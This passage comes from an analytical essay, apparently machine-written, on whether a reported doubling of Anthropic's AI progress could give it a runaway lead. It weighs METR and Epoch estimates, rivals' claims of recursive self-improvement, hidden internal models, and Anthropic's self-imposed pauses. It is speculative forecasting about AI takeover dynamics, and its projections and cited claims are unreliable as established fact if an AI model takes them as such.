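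Anthropic's share may be growing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue is growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If they started with equal revenue and kept growing at these rates, Anthropic would earn about three times as much as OpenAI after a year and could buy more chips. A lead in software could become a lead in hardware this way. But this depends on customers and chip makers, so it is much more like ordinary business success than like an AI that rewrites itself in secret.

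### Did rivals fall behind?

A project that doubles its pace gains on others only if they don't speed up as much. Suppose Anthropic has 5 percent of the world's AI compute, starts with software as good as everyone else's, and now improves it at twice the old pace of 3.6 doublings a year. Suppose also that Anthropic and the others learn nothing from each other, and that everyone buys hardware at the same rate. To match the other 95 percent combined, Anthropic needs software 19 times as efficient as theirs, or about 4.2 extra doublings.

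| Rivals' pace compared with before | Anthropic's relative gain per year | Time until it equals the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 times | 14 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 3.5 times | 2.4 years |
| 1.8 times as fast | 1.6 times | 6 years |
| 2 times as fast | None | Never |

If rivals stood still at their old pace, the acceleration that METR measured would be enough for a local explosion, though one lasting more than a year rather than weeks or months. If they sped up almost as much, it would barely matter. (Equal effective compute is also not equal power.)

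The evidence suggests other AI companies sped up too, though nobody has measured by how much. Epoch AI finds strong signs of acceleration across the industry on three of four measures, and links it to reasoning models, which several companies developed within months of one another. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up after unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. If it was catching up, part of its acceleration only brought it level with its rivals.

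OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" towards its goal of an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so the two companies' speed-ups cannot be compared directly. At Google, Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents. Companies have commercial reasons to make such claims, but taken together, the claims make it unlikely that only Anthropic has a feedback loop.

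Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not describe his company as beyond competitors' reach either. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and called for the whole field to slow down. In November he wrote that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. These gaps are consistent with the lags measured from finished models.

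Those measurements may miss a lead inside the companies. Suppose Anthropic's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, while a rival's is one month ahead. If their public models are equally good, Anthropic has a hidden lead of three months. Its three newer models show that such a gap can exist, but rivals have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't compare them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), has the same limit because it covers public models. Unreleased models also matter more than they used to, because a company can use a model it never sells to help build the next one.

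Judging by the redactions, Anthropic believes that others could go faster if they knew what drives its speed-up. That supports Hanson, because it means the methods would work for outsiders too. The redactions also support Yudkowsky, who expected a leader to keep its best methods secret. It is unclear how long the secrets will last, because staff can change jobs and rivals can rediscover the methods.

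By late November, Anthropic was also slowing itself down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, paused general release of new frontier models, and postponed full internal use of one. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, a six-week delay loses it about as much progress as it used to make in three months, which is as long as many of the leads between companies.

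Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, except for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. A company could then use each new model to improve the next only four to six times a year, even if training took no time. If the rule applied to every company, it would be harder for a small lead to grow quickly, but a wait that only Anthropic observes gives its rivals time to catch up.
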